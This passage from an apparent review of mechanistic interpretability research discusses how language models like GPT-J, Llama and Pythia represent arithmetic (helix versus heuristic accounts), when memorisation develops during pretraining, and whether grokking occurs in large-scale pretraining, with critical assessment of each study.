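To test the helix, researchers changed the first number in a sum and then restored GPT-J's internal activity for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by 8.34. Restoring only the part described by the helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard statistical summary and 3.09 for a polynomial. The helix did worse than the statistical summary on integer division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, so the helix does not capture everything the model represents about numbers.

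In GPT-J, attention heads move the helices for the two numbers to the last position, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Feedforward blocks 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the blocks build that helix, which would show whether the model calculates the sum exactly or pieces it together from approximations. They found weaker evidence for the sum's helix in Llama3.1-8B, and suggest that the Clock method may be one of several that a model uses together.

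The two accounts may describe the same neurons. In GPT-J, the activations of the neurons that mattered most for addition rose and fell periodically with the two numbers and their sum, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A neuron with period 2 responds differently to odd and even numbers, so the classifier of Nikankin and colleagues could label it a remainder heuristic. A neuron with period 100 responds most strongly over a broad range of numbers, so the classifier could label it a range heuristic. Nobody has shown that the labels correspond in this way, but whether researchers see an algorithm or a bag of heuristics may depend partly on whether they look at single neurons or at what the neurons represent together.

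The older models apply their method imprecisely, whichever method it is. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J was right 80.5% of the time and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%, while Llama3.1-8B was right 98.0% of the time.

Later work by Naganna and colleagues supports the heuristic account. In three Llama-3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, they found a core set of neurons that mattered whether a problem was written as symbols, code or a word problem. They then looked for problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. In Llama-3-8B, copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80–85% of those in multiplication, while copying randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

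This is good evidence that the formats share neurons, but weaker evidence about what those neurons calculate. The copied activity came from layer 16 onwards, and a simple classifier could read the answer from the network's activity by layer 19, so the transfer may have supplied a finished answer. Naganna and colleagues also labelled the neurons with Nikankin and colleagues' classifier, so they did not test its categories independently. Only 31% of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B received exactly the same label in all three formats.

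All the models in these studies date from 2021 to 2024. Larger and more recent models may do arithmetic differently, especially if they split numbers into single digits, as Nikankin and colleagues note.

### Memorisation over pretraining

Pretraining is the main stage of a language model's training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The developers of the Pythia models released both the training data and checkpoints from this stage. In September 2026, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues used six Pythia models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to study when memorisation develops (*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*).

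The researchers counted a passage as memorised if the finished model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. They called memorised passages "recited" if they appeared more than five times in the training data and "recollected" if they appeared five times or fewer. For each model they sampled 32 passages of each type, plus two control groups of 32 passages that were repeated as often but not memorised.

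In the one-billion-parameter model, the loss on recited passages had separated from the loss on the controls by step 256 of 143,000, and the loss on recollected passages had done so by step 1,000. By step 10,000, the model's top prediction was correct for over 80% of the tokens in memorised passages. For the controls, the share was a little over half that, so the model could predict many of these tokens without having memorised the passage.

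Eichin and colleagues identify two transitions in training. Around step 5,000, the loss levels off for both memorised and control passages. Around step 20,000, most of their other measurements stabilise, and later training mainly maintains existing memories. Scores on BLiMP, a test of basic English grammar, first plateau near step 10,000 according to the paper's results section, or near step 5,000 according to its discussion. Whichever figure is right, memorisation and grammatical ability develop over the same period.

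To find out why some passages need more repetition, they calculated how each part of a training update changes the loss on a passage:

change in loss = −(sensitivity of the loss) × (size of the update) × cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the update and the direction that would reduce the loss on that passage fastest. A positive cosine means the update helps the model predict the passage, and a negative one means it causes forgetting.

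When the update came from the passage itself, the cosine was about 0.3 to 0.4 for recited passages, 0.25 for recollected ones and 0.18 for the controls. When it came from other training text, the cosine was negative for recited passages but close to zero for recollected ones. Recited passages therefore have to be repeated, because training on other text keeps erasing them. A few exposures are enough for recollected passages, since other text leaves them mostly unchanged.

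These calculations are approximate because the developers had not saved the optimiser's internal state. Eichin and colleagues instead simulated one update at each checkpoint and left out part of the optimiser's rule. Setting a tiny share of a finished model's parameters to zero stopped it from reproducing the memorised passages, with little effect on its predictions for the controls. In models of up to one billion parameters, disabling a single attention head was enough. The model may use that head only to retrieve the passages, which could be stored elsewhere.

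Nikankin and colleagues had also compared checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and found that its arithmetic heuristics developed gradually, with no sign that they replaced an earlier mechanism. But they started at step 23,000, the first checkpoint where they found good arithmetic. Both transitions in memorisation had passed by then, so they would have missed any early stage in which the model relied on memorised sums.

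### Searching for grokking in pretraining

A language model is usually trained on its pretraining text only about once, so there is no small training set on which accuracy reaches 100% and stays there. Researchers therefore need another way to define grokking.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model that sends each input through only some of its subnetworks, called experts. They took 10,000 training samples and 10,000 test questions from each of four areas: mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge. They counted a training sample as memorised once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. Before testing each checkpoint, they briefly trained it to follow instructions.

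They found no single jump across all the data. They then grouped training samples by when the model memorised them and test questions by when its answers became consistently correct, and matched the groups by similarity of content. In the matched groups they show, test accuracy rose after the training loss had levelled off, and the delay was longer for material the model memorised later. They call this local grokking.

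The sharp rises partly result from the grouping. If a group contains only questions the model starts to answer reliably at a certain step, accuracy on that group must rise by that step. Low loss on ordinary text is also a poor sign of memorisation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a sample's loss may settle before the model trains on it, and that other researchers might count this as generalisation.

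They also report that similar inputs came to use similar sequences of experts after the loss had levelled off. The correlation between the distance between sequences and test accuracy was between −0.93 and −0.98. With at most ten checkpoints, though, any two quantities that change steadily during training will be strongly correlated.

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* that the extra training makes it unclear whether the delays in OLMoE come from pretraining. Their own experiment comes closer to an out-of-distribution test. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps on about 200 million tokens of web text and tested them on BLiMP every 100 steps.

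Each BLiMP question tests whether the model gives a higher probability to a correct sentence, such as "Paula references Robert", than to an incorrect one, such as "Paula reference Robert". Muckatira and colleagues identified the words that show which sentence is correct, here "Paula references" and "Paula reference", and checked whether either phrase had appeared in the training text.

The 60-million-parameter model first reached 80% accuracy on questions that contained a phrase from the training text. It reached 80% on the other questions 100 to 900 steps later, depending on the type of grammar and the random seed. Dividing the questions at random into groups of the same sizes seldom produced such long delays.

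This result covers five of BLiMP's 67 sets of questions. Sixty-one were too easy, too hard or otherwise unsuitable for the method, and the researchers dropped another because it showed no delay. The random groups also don't control for word frequency. Phrases made of common words are more likely to occur in the training text, so the model may do well on them early because it knows the words, without having memorised the phrases.

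The late improvements also don't show that the model learned a rule, because they could come from a heuristic. In "Paula references Robert", the verb comes directly after its subject, so agreeing with the nearest noun gives the right answer. The experiment does show a delay between familiar and unfamiliar phrases, but the delay is short compared with grokking on modular arithmetic. BLiMP scores in the Pythia study could also come from heuristics wherever a similar shortcut gives the right answer.

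### Whether three categories are enough

A language model may not have the two distinct groups of circuits found in modular arithmetic. Varma and colleagues expect it to have many circuits with a wide range of speeds. If a model had 1,000 circuits that each handled 0.1% of the test questions and started working abruptly at different times, overall accuracy would rise in steps too small to see, even if every circuit grokked. The smooth curves of pretraining are therefore equally compatible with small-scale grokking and with gradual learning throughout.

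To tell the three apart, researchers have to group the test questions by something other than when the model learns them. Muckatira and colleagues grouped them by type of grammar and by exposure.

A second difficulty is that many heuristics together can amount to a rule. Sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 lie between 0 and 198. Ten detectors for the last digit and twenty for the range (0–9, 10–19 and so on up to 190–199) would be enough to identify every sum. Each detector is crude, but if all 30 respond correctly, together they solve all 10,000 problems.

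The arithmetic neurons also differ from the modular division heuristic "zero divided by anything is zero", which fully answers some questions. A neuron that favours results between 150 and 180 can't answer any question by itself. The equations of Davies and colleagues count a training example as correct only if at least one pattern gets it right on its own, so they can't represent neurons that produce correct answers only in combination.

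Treated as a single pattern, the whole bag of heuristics would cover most of the arithmetic the model can do, work on new problems of the same kind and develop gradually over training. By those measures it would look more like the slow rule than like a heuristic. The remaining difference would appear outside the range of the training data. A general procedure for carrying digits would still work on larger numbers, but detectors for particular ranges would not.

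The three arithmetic studies do not test this, because they use only numbers that the model reads and writes as single tokens. Longer numbers would be a natural next test, but a model that fails on them might still add short numbers by an exact rule. It has to combine several tokens to read a longer number, and it could fail at that step.
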